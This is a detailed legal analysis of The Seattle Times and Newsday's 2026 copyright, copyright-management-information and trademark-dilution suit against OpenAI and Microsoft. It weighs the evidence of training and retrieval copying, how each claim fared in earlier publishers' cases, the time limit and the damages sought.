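OpenAI used to list all three programs under its robots.txt instructions. It changed the wording on 9 December 2025, according to *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* also reported that Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, spotted the change and concluded that ChatGPT-User would no longer obey the file. OpenAI has a sensible argument for this, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt before opening a page. But a browser shows the newspaper's own page, with its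 advertisements and subscription offers, while ChatGPT may give the reader an answer that replaces it.

The newspapers allege that OpenAI did not begin supporting robots.txt until August 2023, after it had trained GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that it did not disclose the crawlers it had used before then. A publisher that did not know a crawler's name had little way to block it except by banning every program it had not specifically approved. A later ban would not remove articles from datasets that OpenAI had already built.

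Newsday's robots.txt file now disallows crawling by OpenAI and Common Crawl, but the newspapers do not say when Newsday added those instructions. They do not mention a similar block by The Seattle Times or cite any visit by an OpenAI crawler that ignored Newsday's file. Newsday could look for such visits in its server records, because OpenAI publishes the names and IP addresses its crawlers use.

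The Seattle Times's terms of service forbid using its articles for "training or grounding purposes". Grounding means giving a model retrieved text to answer from. The terms also ban unauthorised scraping and products that could replace a subscription. The version quoted in the complaint dates from July 2026, two months before the suit, and the newspapers do not say when the AI clause first appeared. Newsday's terms of October 2023 also ban scraping.

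These terms are good evidence that the newspapers refuse permission now, but weak evidence of what they told scrapers in 2017 or 2018. The newspapers are not suing for breach of contract. The missing AI clause matters less than it might seem, because a copyright owner can object to copying without having forbidden it in advance.

### How bylines and copyright notices could disappear

Besides the article, a web page has menus, advertisements, links to other stories and a footer, which a developer who wants clean text has to remove. For WebText, Radford and colleagues extracted the main text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. OpenAI used a version of Newspaper again for the links it added in WebText2.

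The newspapers allege that this process removed their articles' copyright management information (CMI). Both papers print a copyright notice below the article on each web page, and an extractor that keeps only the article would very probably drop it. It is less clear whether headlines and bylines were removed. The Newspaper extractor can return them separately from the article's text, so whether they were kept depended on what OpenAI decided to save.

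OpenAI has confirmed that it used the two programs, but the newspapers plead on information and belief how the programs affected their own articles. They provide no example of a stored Seattle Times or Newsday article with its details missing. They also allege that OpenAI removed the details intentionally, knowing or having reason to know that this would help to hide infringement. Developers also have an innocent reason to remove footers, since they do not want a model to learn thousands of copies of the same one. The extraction programs are therefore much better evidence that OpenAI removed the notices than of its reason for removing them.

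### Fetching current articles

The newspapers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft still copy their work for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They say the companies crawl the web to build searchable indexes that include the newspapers' articles, and that the companies' products also take text directly from the newspapers' websites when users ask about current events. The newspapers make both allegations on information and belief. The complaint contains no example labeled as a RAG answer.

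The gap is surprising because outsiders can test RAG more easily than training. A newspaper can publish an article, ask ChatGPT about it an hour later and check its own server records for a visit from ChatGPT-User.

The newspapers link the copying to the companies' commercial success. They say that Bing first passed 100 million daily users after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology in February 2023, and that visits to its pages rose by more than 15 percent in the next six weeks. They also say that ChatGPT's advertising business reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in August 2026. These figures show that the products attracted users and advertisers, but not how much news contributed compared with everything else a chatbot can do.

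### The Boeing passage

The most striking example comes from The Seattle Times's Pulitzer-winning coverage of the Boeing 737 MAX. The newspapers say that an OpenAI model reproduced 88 consecutive words of one article after receiving a prompt that included the headline and web address. A match that long does not happen by chance, and the wording is too specific to be a stock phrase, so the text almost certainly came from the article or a copy of it.

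The newspapers say the examples prove that the model recalled the text from training, because the user had not supplied it. They overlook the possibility that ChatGPT could have opened the article online and copied from it. A chatbot with internet access can use a web address to find the page, and The Seattle Times allows a new visitor one free page view.

The model could not have learned the article from WebText2, the dataset whose heavy weighting the newspapers emphasise, because WebText2 includes no links posted after October 2018 and the series covered events in 2019. It could have learned the article from Common Crawl, a later dataset or another website that reproduced the passage.

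The newspapers do not name the model, date the test, give the full prompt or say whether web search was switched on. GeekWire reported that the user supplied "just" the headline and address, but the newspapers write only that the prompt "included" them. Repeating the test with search switched off would largely settle whether the 88 words came from training or retrieval. If the model still produced them, it must have retained them from training. If it could not, retrieval would be the more likely explanation, and the example would support the RAG allegation instead.

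Memory and retrieval would both involve copying the newspaper's words, so the example helps The Seattle Times either way. It does not show how often an ordinary reader would receive such a passage. The newspapers claim that people who want to avoid the paywall "need only ask ChatGPT for help", but the 88-word passage is the length of a long paragraph, much shorter than a newspaper investigation.

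### The four Newsday passages

The Newsday examples are shorter and much weaker. In the complaint, the newspapers show four extracts beside output from an unnamed model but don't give the prompts. The match lengths below are counted from those extracts.

| Subject | Longest unbroken match | Difference in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane aid for Puerto Rico | 21 words | An ellipsis replaces a phrase about Puerto Rico's governments |
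| Long Island jobs | 20 words | Different employment figures |
| Kate Spade's handbag company | 19 words | An ellipsis, and an added reference to the company's website |
| Long Island jobs, second extract | 15 words | "State" added at the start and "in employment" at the end |

The sentence about Puerto Rico probably did not originate with Newsday. InsuranceNewsNet's *Trump lashes out at Puerto Rico as House passes aid package* contains the same sentence without the phrase that Newsday included, so it matches the model's output exactly, apart from the ellipsis. *White House requests $5B to ease Puerto Rico fiscal crisis* (2017), from the news agency Associated Press, uses several of the same distinctive expressions, including "unsustainable cash shortfalls". Most likely, the agency wrote the passage and many outlets published it, with Newsday's version adding a few words. The model may have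 learned or retrieved it from any of them.

The Kate Spade passage also resembles text published outside Newsday. The Philadelphia television station 6abc published nearly the same sentence about the number of shops, and Culture Trip's *Kate Spade's Legacy in the Wake of Her Death* credits it to the Associated Press. The model's output is closer to Newsday's wording, since both have "more than 140" shops and "the United States", whereas the other two have "over 140" and "the U.S." But the output also cites the company's website, which Newsday's extract does not, so another outlet's version could be closer still.

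If the Associated Press wrote these sentences, Newsday may not own the copyright in them. The agency has also licensed its work to OpenAI since July 2023, so OpenAI could have had permission to train a later model on the wording. The newspapers do not discuss either problem.

The two passages about jobs rely on essentially the same sentence, which explains that the Labor Department compares each month with the same month a year earlier because the local data are not seasonally adjusted. Newsday seems to use this explanation regularly in its employment reports, with small changes. In the first passage, the model combined the explanation with a figure for government jobs that does not appear in the Newsday text beside it.

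Even so, these may be the best evidence that OpenAI trained on Newsday. The sentence concerns local statistics, so it is less likely to have come from a national news agency. If dozens of monthly reports containing it were in the training data, the model could have learned it through repetition. That would suggest the model memorized language Newsday reuses, rather than a particular article. Retrieval is also a possible explanation here. Copyright would give the sentence little protection because it explains a method and there are few natural ways to phrase it.

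Under Newsday's ethics policy, its journalists commit plagiarism if they copy as few as seven to ten consecutive words without attribution. All four outputs exceed that. However, plagiarism is not the same as copyright infringement, and copyright law has no fixed word limit.

None of the examples clearly shows copying from behind Newsday's full paywall. The Puerto Rico and Kate Spade stories date from 2017 and 2018, before even Newsday's metered paywall, and the newspapers give no dates for the jobs reports. The newspapers also identify no output from Copilot or Bing. A complaint does not have to contain all of a plaintiff's evidence, though, and the newspapers describe the Boeing passage as one of many examples.

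### False attribution

The newspapers also allege that the companies' products generate made-up material and attribute it to The Seattle Times or Newsday, or credit the newspapers' own reporting to someone else. This could seriously damage a newspaper. For example, readers may blame The Seattle Times for a false accusation in an article that it never published and so cannot correct.

The allegation of false attribution is plausible because chatbots do sometimes invent sources, but the newspapers don't cite a false story, a question that produced one or a reader who believed it. The Boeing and Newsday examples concern only copied wording. The lack of an example is a significant weakness because the trademark claims rely partly on false attribution.

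### What the newspapers said on filing

In his memo to staff about the suit, Alan Fisco objected to the use of The Seattle Times's journalism "without our consent or compensation", Jaiswal reported. Fisco, who had become chief executive on 1 January 2026, presented the dispute as one about permission and payment, which leaves room for a licence. The complaint is more alarming, comparing AI trained on journalism to "a snake eating its own tail" and warning that independent reporting will struggle to survive if the companies win.

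Tara Rogers, speaking for Newsday, said the two papers were protecting "our respective unique content", according to D'Auria. That phrase describes the Boeing investigation well, but not the passages about Puerto Rico and Kate Spade, which other news outlets also published.

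## The seven claims and how similar ones have fared

The Seattle Times and Newsday bring seven claims, or counts. The first two are for copyright infringement, the next two concern copyright management information (CMI), and the last three are for trademark dilution.

| Count | Claim | Who sues | Who is sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct copyright infringement | Both newspapers | All ten defendants |
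| 2 | Vicarious copyright infringement | Both newspapers | Microsoft and six OpenAI companies |
| 3 | Removing CMI | Both newspapers | All ten defendants |
| 4 | Distributing works without their CMI | Both newspapers | All ten defendants |
| 5 | Trademark dilution, federal law | Both newspapers | All ten defendants |
| 6 | Trademark dilution, Washington law | The Seattle Times | All ten defendants |
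| 7 | Trademark dilution, New York law | Newsday | All ten defendants |

Manhattan judges have already ruled on most of these claims in other publishers' cases. The two most important opinions are by Judge Stein. *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), issued in April, covers the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), issued that December, covers Ziff Davis.

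Both opinions are rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim, so a publisher whose claim survives has not yet proved anything. A plaintiff whose claim is dismissed without prejudice can try again with better allegations, while a dismissal with prejudice bars that plaintiff from bringing the claim again. The rulings do not bind The Seattle Times or Newsday, but they are the best available guide to how Stein would rule on the same allegations.

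### Direct infringement

Each newspaper must show that it owns a valid copyright in an article and that the defendants copied the article's protected expression. The newspapers use this one count for every kind of copying: building datasets, training models, retrieving pages and producing answers.

The allegation about training should reach the fair use stage without much trouble. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss many of the earlier publishers' claims, but Microsoft did not challenge the central allegation that the companies had copied articles for training, and OpenAI argued only that the oldest copying was outside the time limit. Their main defense is fair use, which usually depends on evidence that a judge does not have when a case begins.

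The Seattle Times is better placed than Newsday here, because it has both the WebText domain list and the Boeing passage behind it.

The case against Microsoft is weaker. The newspapers usually write "Defendants" without separating the companies, but direct infringement requires Microsoft to have done some copying itself. That allegation is best supported for the Bing index and Copilot's retrieval of web pages, but the newspapers give no example of an answer from either product.

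Claims about chatbot answers depend on how much of an article's expression an answer contains. The Center for Investigative Reporting sued over ChatGPT's summaries, which it called abridgements of its articles. Stein dismissed that claim with prejudice in April 2025 because the summaries were not substantially similar to the articles. OpenAI relied on that ruling when it asked him to dismiss book authors' claims about ChatGPT's output, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He refused in October 2025, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

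The two rulings are easy to reconcile. A detailed summary of a novel can take a good deal of protected expression because the novelist invented the characters and plot, whereas a news story consists largely of facts, which anyone may repeat. The 88 words about Boeing therefore give The Seattle Times a much stronger claim than its broader complaint that ChatGPT paraphrases its reporting.

The newspapers may also have to wait for a decision on the newer models. In December 2025, Stein paused Ziff Davis's claims about nine models, from o1 to GPT-5, because gathering evidence on them would burden OpenAI and delay the other cases. The Seattle Times and Newsday are suing over all nine and several later ones.

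### Vicarious infringement

A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if it didn't know about it. The newspapers say Microsoft controlled and profited from OpenAI's copying, and that OpenAI's parent companies did the same with their subsidiaries' copying.

Microsoft's profit is easier to show than its control over OpenAI. It sells Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, but its computing platform and minority stake do not show that it could decide what OpenAI copied. A contract that let Microsoft inspect or veto the training data would much strengthen the newspapers' position, but they do not cite one.

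The New York Times and the Daily News group made the same claim, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss it in the motions he decided in April 2025. That gives the newspapers some reason to expect this count to survive the early stage of the case, but no court has ruled that it is sound.

Judges have dismissed vicarious claims against other AI companies. One against Anthropic failed because the music publishers had only suggested that unidentified users might ask for copyrighted lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar, in California, dismissed authors' vicarious claims against the chipmaker Nvidia but let their other claims continue, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Both sets of plaintiffs could try again. The Anthropic ruling is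 a poor match for the newspapers' case because the newspapers say that OpenAI itself infringed, so they do not need to identify a user who did.

The newspapers also made mistakes in drafting this count. They list OpenAI LP among the companies that supervised OpenAI OpCo, but they say elsewhere that OpenAI OpCo is the new name of OpenAI LP, so they accuse one company of supervising itself. They also leave out the OpenAI Foundation, which they say controls the company that now runs ChatGPT. They can correct these errors in an amended complaint, and both OpenAI OpCo and the Foundation remain defendants to the direct infringement claim.

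### Removing copyright management information

The third count relies on section 1202(b)(1) of the copyright statute, which was added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The newspapers must show that their articles carried copyright management information (CMI) and that the defendants intentionally removed it. They must also show that the defendants knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would cause, help or hide infringement. Deliberately deleting a copyright notice is therefore not enough by itself, which is why lawyers call this a double test of knowledge.

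Publishers have had mixed results with the claim that OpenAI removed copyright management information (CMI), depending on how precisely they described the removal. The New York Times argued that ChatGPT's answers lacked CMI, so OpenAI must have removed it in training. Stein dismissed that claim in April 2025 because the answers contained only extracts, so the copies in the dataset could still have had their notices. He let the claims by the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed because they named the extraction programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, and explained how these separated an article from its copyright notice. The Center also alleged that OpenAI chose not to save authors and titles when using Newspaper, because Dragnet usually could not extract them and OpenAI wanted the two sets of text to be consistent.

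The Seattle Times and Newsday also name both programs, but they explain less about them and rely partly on what other publishers have alleged. That is probably enough to survive a motion to dismiss, since Stein already knows how the programs are supposed to work. Newsday's position is weaker because it has no evidence that its website was in WebText.

The same claim against Microsoft will probably fail. Stein dismissed it in all three cases in April 2025 because the publishers had not described anything Microsoft did to remove CMI. The Seattle Times and Newsday address this in one sentence, alleging on information and belief that Microsoft "likewise" made copies without CMI.

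Judges disagree about the more basic question of whether removing CMI from a private dataset harms anyone. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In November 2024 another Manhattan judge, McMahon (2024), dismissed two news websites' claims on this ground in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, because they had not shown that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy of their articles without the identifying details. She also refused to let them seek an order against future copying, because ChatGPT drew on so much text that it seemed unlikely to plagiarise one of their articles.

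McMahon relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a Supreme Court case about false alerts in consumers' credit files. The Court held that people whose files TransUnion had never sent to anyone had suffered no concrete harm. She thought the websites' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, and that the law on CMI did not address that grievance.

Two other judges in the same court took the opposite view. In The Intercept's case, Judge Jed Rakoff let the removal claim proceed against OpenAI, according to FindLaw's copy of his opinion. He compared removing CMI to ordinary copyright infringement, which has always been an injury to property. Stein agreed in his April 2025 opinion. He wrote that *TransUnion* was different because the Supreme Court had compared the false alerts to defamation, which requires publication, while infringement does not. He also accepted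 that removing CMI could hide the copying and so cost publishers subscriptions and licence fees.

Stein's view would help The Seattle Times and Newsday if he gets their case. Raw Story and AlterNet also hoped to benefit from it. After their case passed to Stein, they asked him in their *Notice of Motion* to reconsider both the dismissal and the refusal to let them amend their complaint. But the disagreement will last until the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind all three judges, settles it.

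McMahon better explains why publishers bring this claim, since few would have sued over missing footers if OpenAI had paid for the articles. But she isn't necessarily right about injury, because a publisher can be more upset about unpaid copying and still be harmed by the removal of a notice that would have helped it discover the copying.

### Distributing articles without their CMI

The fourth count is based on Section 1202(b)(3), which forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission. The distributor must also know, or have reason to know, that this will cause, help or hide infringement. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that OpenAI and Microsoft distributed such copies to chatbot users and between themselves.

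In April 2025 Stein rejected both theories. The New York Times and the Daily News group had shown him many passages that ChatGPT had repeated, including more than 100 pages of examples from the Times. He held that extracts were not "copies of works", a phrase that in this part of the law covers only copies of all or nearly all of a work. He reasoned that otherwise anyone who quoted a few paragraphs without a copyright notice might be liable.

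The Center for Investigative Reporting argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had distributed copies to each other, relying mainly on Satya Nadella's remark that "we have the data". Stein read the whole interview and concluded that Nadella was reassuring customers about Microsoft's own abilities in case OpenAI disappeared. The Seattle Times and Newsday make the same allegation and quote the same remark, but add no date, dataset or document. This part of their fourth count will almost certainly fail unless they find better evidence.

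Stein let Ziff Davis's version of this claim continue against OpenAI in December 2025, for two reasons. First, Ziff Davis had found complete articles in ChatGPT's answers, and it said hundreds more were in a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Second, Ziff Davis answered OpenAI's argument that showing text on a screen is only a display. OpenAI's terms of use purport to give users ownership of ChatGPT's output, which goes beyond displaying it, and the licence for the WebText sample lets anyone copy, publish or sell the data.

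The Seattle Times and Newsday make the terms-of-use argument but don't provide a complete article. Their longest example is the 88-word Boeing passage, the kind of extract Stein found insufficient in April 2025. The count is likely to fail as it stands.

The Seattle Times may be able to fix this defect easily. The newspapers mention the published WebText sample but do not say whether they searched it. If Ziff Davis found hundreds of its articles there, The Seattle Times, whose website ranked 221st in the full dataset, has a fair chance of finding some too. A complete Seattle Times article in the sample without its copyright notice would satisfy Stein's test against OpenAI. It would also weaken McMahon's objection to the third count, because OpenAI would have made the stripped article public. It would not help against Microsoft, since the newspapers do not say that Microsoft published the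 sample or gave users ownership of its chatbots' answers.

### Trademark dilution under federal law

Dilution law protects a famous name even if nobody is confused about who made a product. The newspapers must show that their names were famous before the defendants began using them commercially, and that this use is likely to blur or tarnish the names. A name is famous only if "the general consuming public of the United States" widely recognises it as identifying a product's source. Courts consider how widely the owner has advertised and sold products under the name, how many people recognise it and whether it is federally registered.

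Stein has been fairly generous about fame at the pleading stage. In April 2025 he accepted that newspapers in the Daily News group had plausibly alleged fame, although they are regional. They had a long history, national circulation, millions of readers, many awards and attention from other news organisations.

Stein was stricter with Ziff Davis, which claimed that seven of its names were famous. He accepted only Mashable, partly because of how Ziff Davis had worded its claims. It had stated that the Mashable publication operated "under the MASHABLE Mark", but for the other six names it had described only the popularity of the publications, whose websites had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million monthly visitors.

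The Seattle Times and Newsday write that their publications operate "under Plaintiffs' Marks", and they list their prizes, years of use and federal registrations. That may well be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. However, each name has to be famous by itself, and their section on fame gives one combined audience for both newspapers, "several million readers monthly". Stein criticised Ziff Davis for combining revenue figures in a similar way.

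Proving fame would be much harder. The Seattle Times's website has about 6 million monthly visitors and Newsday's about 2.1 million. Even if every visitor were a different American, they would make up less than 2 percent of the population for The Seattle Times and about 0.6 percent for Newsday. People can know a newspaper they never read, but the two newspapers cite no survey showing that people in Texas or Ohio know theirs.

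The newspapers' 30 Pulitzers show what other journalists think of them, which is weak evidence about the general public. The newspapers also say that "the news-media consuming public in particular" recognises their names. Congress deliberately ruled out this kind of argument in 2006 by requiring recognition among the general public, which excludes names known only within one market or region.

The Seattle Times faces a further complication because its name describes what it is. Someone in Texas who had never heard of the paper would still guess that it was a newspaper from Seattle, so a survey would have to separate people who recognise the name from people who can work out what it means. Newsday has a more distinctive name but a smaller and more local readership.

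The newspapers are probably not famous in the sense federal law requires. The Seattle Times has the better chance because of its Boeing coverage and its larger audience outside its home region, but it has not yet offered nearly enough evidence.

Even a famous newspaper would need to show dilution, which is hard to do without an example of false attribution. ChatGPT does not dilute The Seattle Times's name by citing the paper as the source of something it did report, because federal law allows people to use a famous name to refer to its owner. The newspapers also object that chatbots credit their reporting to someone else. That could harm them, but an answer that doesn't mention Newsday can hardly tarnish its name.

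Other publishers have recently dropped their dilution claims. The New York Times did so "in the interest of judicial economy", according to its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), and the Daily News group soon did the same, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times' strategy* (2026). Judge Stein dismissed both sets of claims with prejudice on 6 August 2026, according to the orders quoted in the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

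In a separate order the same day, Stein granted Ziff Davis's request to dismiss its federal and state dilution claims. He dismissed them with prejudice for the older models and without prejudice for the nine models on which he had paused claims, so Ziff Davis can sue again over those nine.

OpenAI presents these orders as proof that the publishers' claims do not "hold up under scrutiny". That is misleading for dilution, because the publishers withdrew those claims and Stein did not rule on their merits. Still, The New York Times has one of the best-known names in journalism and had spent more than two years on its case. If it decided that dilution was not worth pursuing, The Seattle Times and Newsday have little reason to expect the same claim to do better for them.

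### Dilution under Washington and New York law

The two state claims do not require national fame. The Seattle Times pleads that under Washington law a name has to be famous only within the state. Factors include how long and how widely the owner has used the name there, how well people in the state know it, and whether it is registered.

The Seattle Times should be able to show this. It has used its name since 1896, although it often published as the Seattle Daily Times until 1966. It reaches about 1.7 million adults a month in the Seattle-Tacoma area. Neither of Stein's 2025 opinions on news publishers deals with Washington's dilution law, so this claim has no close precedent against OpenAI or Microsoft.

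New York does not require fame at all. Newsday must show that its name is distinctive, either inherently or because the public has come to associate it with the newspaper, and that the defendants are likely to blur or tarnish it. A name that a newspaper has used since 1940 and registered in 1997 should qualify. (Newsday again claims "several million" monthly readers here, although elsewhere the newspapers put its website's audience at about 2.1 million.)

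The Daily News group sued under the same New York law, and Microsoft argued that the law unconstitutionally interfered with trade between states. Stein rejected that argument in April 2025. He held that the law does not discriminate against businesses from other states, and that any burden on them does not clearly outweigh the law's benefits to New York.

The state claims are therefore stronger than the federal one on fame, but no stronger on dilution itself. The lack of examples weakens them too. The newspapers could find examples without the companies' help by asking ChatGPT and Copilot about local news and saving any answers that invent a Seattle Times or Newsday story. The New York Times and the Daily News group included such answers in their complaints.

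### The claims the newspapers left out

The newspapers' lawyers, Lacy Koonce and Brendan Kehoe of the New York firm Klaris Law, had nearly three years of rulings to learn from before they filed. They seem to have studied the Ziff Davis case closely, whether or not their firm also represents Ziff Davis. Their arguments about names "operating under" trademarks and about OpenAI's terms of use match the two on which Ziff Davis had succeeded. They also avoided four claims that had failed for other publishers.

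One claim is contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. The earlier publishers argued that if ChatGPT's users infringed by generating copies of articles, OpenAI and Microsoft were responsible for supplying the means. Stein accepted this as plausible in April 2025. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about whether an internet provider was liable for its customers' piracy. Daily News (2026) acknowledged in a filing that the decision "reshaped" the standard. OpenAI argued in June that the ruling eliminated the publishers' theory, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

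The publishers agreed to drop the theory that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. On 6 August Stein dismissed with prejudice the Times's and Daily News group's claims based on it. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already removed its contributory infringement claim from its complaint. Ziff Davis's claim ended on the same terms as its dilution claims, with prejudice for the older models and without prejudice for the nine newer ones.

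The Times and the Daily News group also tried to add a new contributory claim against Microsoft that would fit the *Cox* decision. MLex, a legal news service, reported in *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) that Stein refused because they had not justified such a change "at this late stage". The Seattle Times and Newsday could have brought such a claim because they were starting a new case, but they chose not to. That leaves their weak vicarious claim as the main way to hold Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's copying.

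The newspapers also left out "hot news" misappropriation, an old doctrine that lets a news organisation sue a rival for selling its time-sensitive reporting as the rival's own. The Times and the Daily News group had made such claims, and Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice. Most of their test questions asked for an article by title, so the users already knew where the text came from, and many answers repeated the title. The Boeing example would have had the same defect, because the prompt contained the article's headline and web address.

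Ziff Davis had claimed that its articles unjustly enriched OpenAI. Stein dismissed the claim because federal copyright law already covers unauthorised copying, and states cannot create an equivalent right.

He also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt. He wrote that the file does not control access to a website any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

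Newsday's full paywall looks much more like a technical barrier than a notice asking crawlers to stay out. The newspapers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of bypassing their paywalls but do not sue under the law against bypassing technical barriers, most likely because they do not know how the companies obtained the articles. To win such a claim, they would have to show that a crawler had bypassed the paywall.

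The lawyers kept the Nadella quotation, the theory that OpenAI and Microsoft distributed articles to each other, and the unsupported CMI claim against Microsoft, all of which Stein had rejected. They also added three dilution claims a month after other publishers had dropped theirs. Including a doubtful claim at the start of a case takes little effort, and another judge might accept it or better evidence might support it. But the copyright claim against OpenAI is much stronger than the rest, and the companies can easily attack the extra claims.

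### The three-year time limit

The three-year time limit for suing runs from discovery. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued on 4 September 2026, so they can sue over older copying only if they neither knew nor should have known about it before 4 September 2023.

OpenAI built WebText and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 well before then. It has already argued that The New York Times and the Daily News group waited too long to sue over training in 2019 and 2020. Stein rejected that argument at the pleading stage in his April 2025 opinion, because OpenAI has to prove that a claim is late and had not shown that the publishers should have known about the copying three years before they sued.

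OpenAI's best evidence was a November 2020 New York Times article reporting that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein thought this was too general to alert the Times to the copying of its own articles. Copyright owners have no duty to search the internet for infringement, and the Second Circuit does not apply a stricter rule to large, sophisticated publishers. A defendant must point to specific facts that would have prompted the owner to investigate.

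The Seattle Times and Newsday are in a weaker position because they sued later. The cut-off date was 27 December 2020 for The New York Times, almost two years before ChatGPT existed, and 30 April 2021 for the Daily News group. For The Seattle Times and Newsday, it was 4 September 2023. By then, ChatGPT had been famous for months, and the Associated Press had publicly licensed its archive to OpenAI. On 24 August 2023, The Guardian reported that The New York Times, CNN and Australia's ABC had blocked OpenAI's crawler. The Seattle Times and Newsday cite that article in their own complaint.

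OpenAI can argue that any newspaper following its own industry should have started asking questions by the cut-off. Newsday's terms forbidding AI training took effect just over five weeks later, on 12 October 2023, so someone there had probably been thinking about the problem for a while. The newspapers can reply that a general worry about AI training is not the same as learning that OpenAI had copied their articles. On Stein's reasoning in 2025, the newspapers have the better argument, though the question is closer than it was for The New York Times.

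The WebText domain list, part of OpenAI's documentation for GPT-2, poses a greater time-limit risk to The Seattle Times than the documents OpenAI relied on in 2025, because it includes the newspaper's website and they did not. The list is the newspaper's best evidence of copying, but it is also the best evidence that the newspaper could have discovered the copying years earlier. OpenAI would still need to show why anyone at The Seattle Times should have been looking through a language model's technical files before September 2023. Newsday cites no ranking for its own website, so its proof of copying is weaker, but the time limit is also less of a risk for it.

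The newspapers will probably survive a motion to dismiss on this point, because what they should have known is a question of fact. Emails and board papers could still show that some claims are too late. For example, if someone at The Seattle Times found the domain list in 2022, its claims over WebText and GPT-2 would probably fail. If the claims are in time, the newspapers can seek damages for the old copying as well as the new. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that there is no separate three-year limit on damages, but it did not decide whether the discovery rule is correct.

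The same time limit affects the CMI claims. OpenAI removed any notices from WebText when it built the dataset, and Stein applied his reasoning about late discovery to those claims too. In the Ziff Davis case, OpenAI also argued that claims based on the published WebText sample were too old, but Stein refused to consider this because OpenAI first raised it in its final written argument. If The Seattle Times finds its articles in the sample, OpenAI can make the argument on time.

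Claims over newer copying are much less likely to be too late, because each act of infringement starts its own three-year period, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). If OpenAI copied a Seattle Times article again to train a model in 2024, the newspaper could sue over that copy until at least 2027, even if it had always known about the copying for GPT-2. Leaving a dataset unused on a server would not start a new period, but OpenAI would normally make fresh copies of the text when it trained another model.

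The time limit for suing is least of a problem for the claims about RAG. When ChatGPT fetches an article that Newsday published this morning, the copy is at most a few hours old. The time limit is not a real threat to claims about OpenAI's later models either, but newer copying is generally harder to prove because OpenAI disclosed the least about those models. It disclosed the most about GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the time limit is a real threat.

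## The remedies sought: money, an injunction and the destruction of models

The Seattle Times and Newsday are seeking money but do not say how much, whereas the nine Alden papers demanded more than $10 billion. They also ask for a permanent injunction against further copying, extra damages under trademark law, their legal fees, and the destruction of every dataset and language model that incorporates their work. They have demanded a jury, which would set the statutory damages, while a judge would rule on the injunction and the destruction.

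### Actual and statutory damages

A copyright owner who wins can choose between two measures of damages at any time before final judgment. One is the owner's actual loss plus the profits the infringer made from the infringement. For the use of articles in training, this would probably yield little by the standards of these cases. The clearest loss is an unpaid licence fee of perhaps a few million dollars a year. The newspapers could add lost subscriptions, but only those they can trace to the chatbots. They would struggle to claim much of OpenAI's profits, because their articles were a tiny part of the text its models were trained on.

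The other measure, statutory damages, requires no proof of loss. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. One award covers every infringement of the same work in the case, so The Seattle Times would receive a single award for a Boeing article even if OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Suing Microsoft as well does not double the award where the two companies are jointly liable. A court reached that conclusion in a photographer's dispute with two picture agencies and The Washington Post, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Agence France Presse v. Morel* (2013). If Microsoft copied the article into the Bing index on its own, The Seattle Times could argue for a second award.

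Awards can be very large even without proof of a loss. The copyright scholars Samuelson and Wheatland describe a case against MP3.com, which had bought CDs and copied them into a database. The judge found the infringement wilful and announced that he would award $25,000 for each of about 4,700 CDs, a potential total of more than $118 million. There was no evidence that the record companies had lost anything or that MP3.com had made a profit.

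The newspapers have little chance of winning the $150,000 maximum for training. They would have to prove wilfulness, meaning that OpenAI knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the likelihood. OpenAI can answer that it believed training was fair use, and it is hard to call that belief reckless when some federal judges share it. Wilfulness would be easier to prove if the companies had deliberately got around Newsday's paywall.

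### Late registration

Section 412 of the copyright statute could exclude many articles from the calculation of statutory damages. An owner generally cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees if the infringement began before the work was registered, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. If Newsday published an article on 1 March and OpenAI copied it in April, Newsday could still claim statutory damages by registering it in May, but not by registering it in July.

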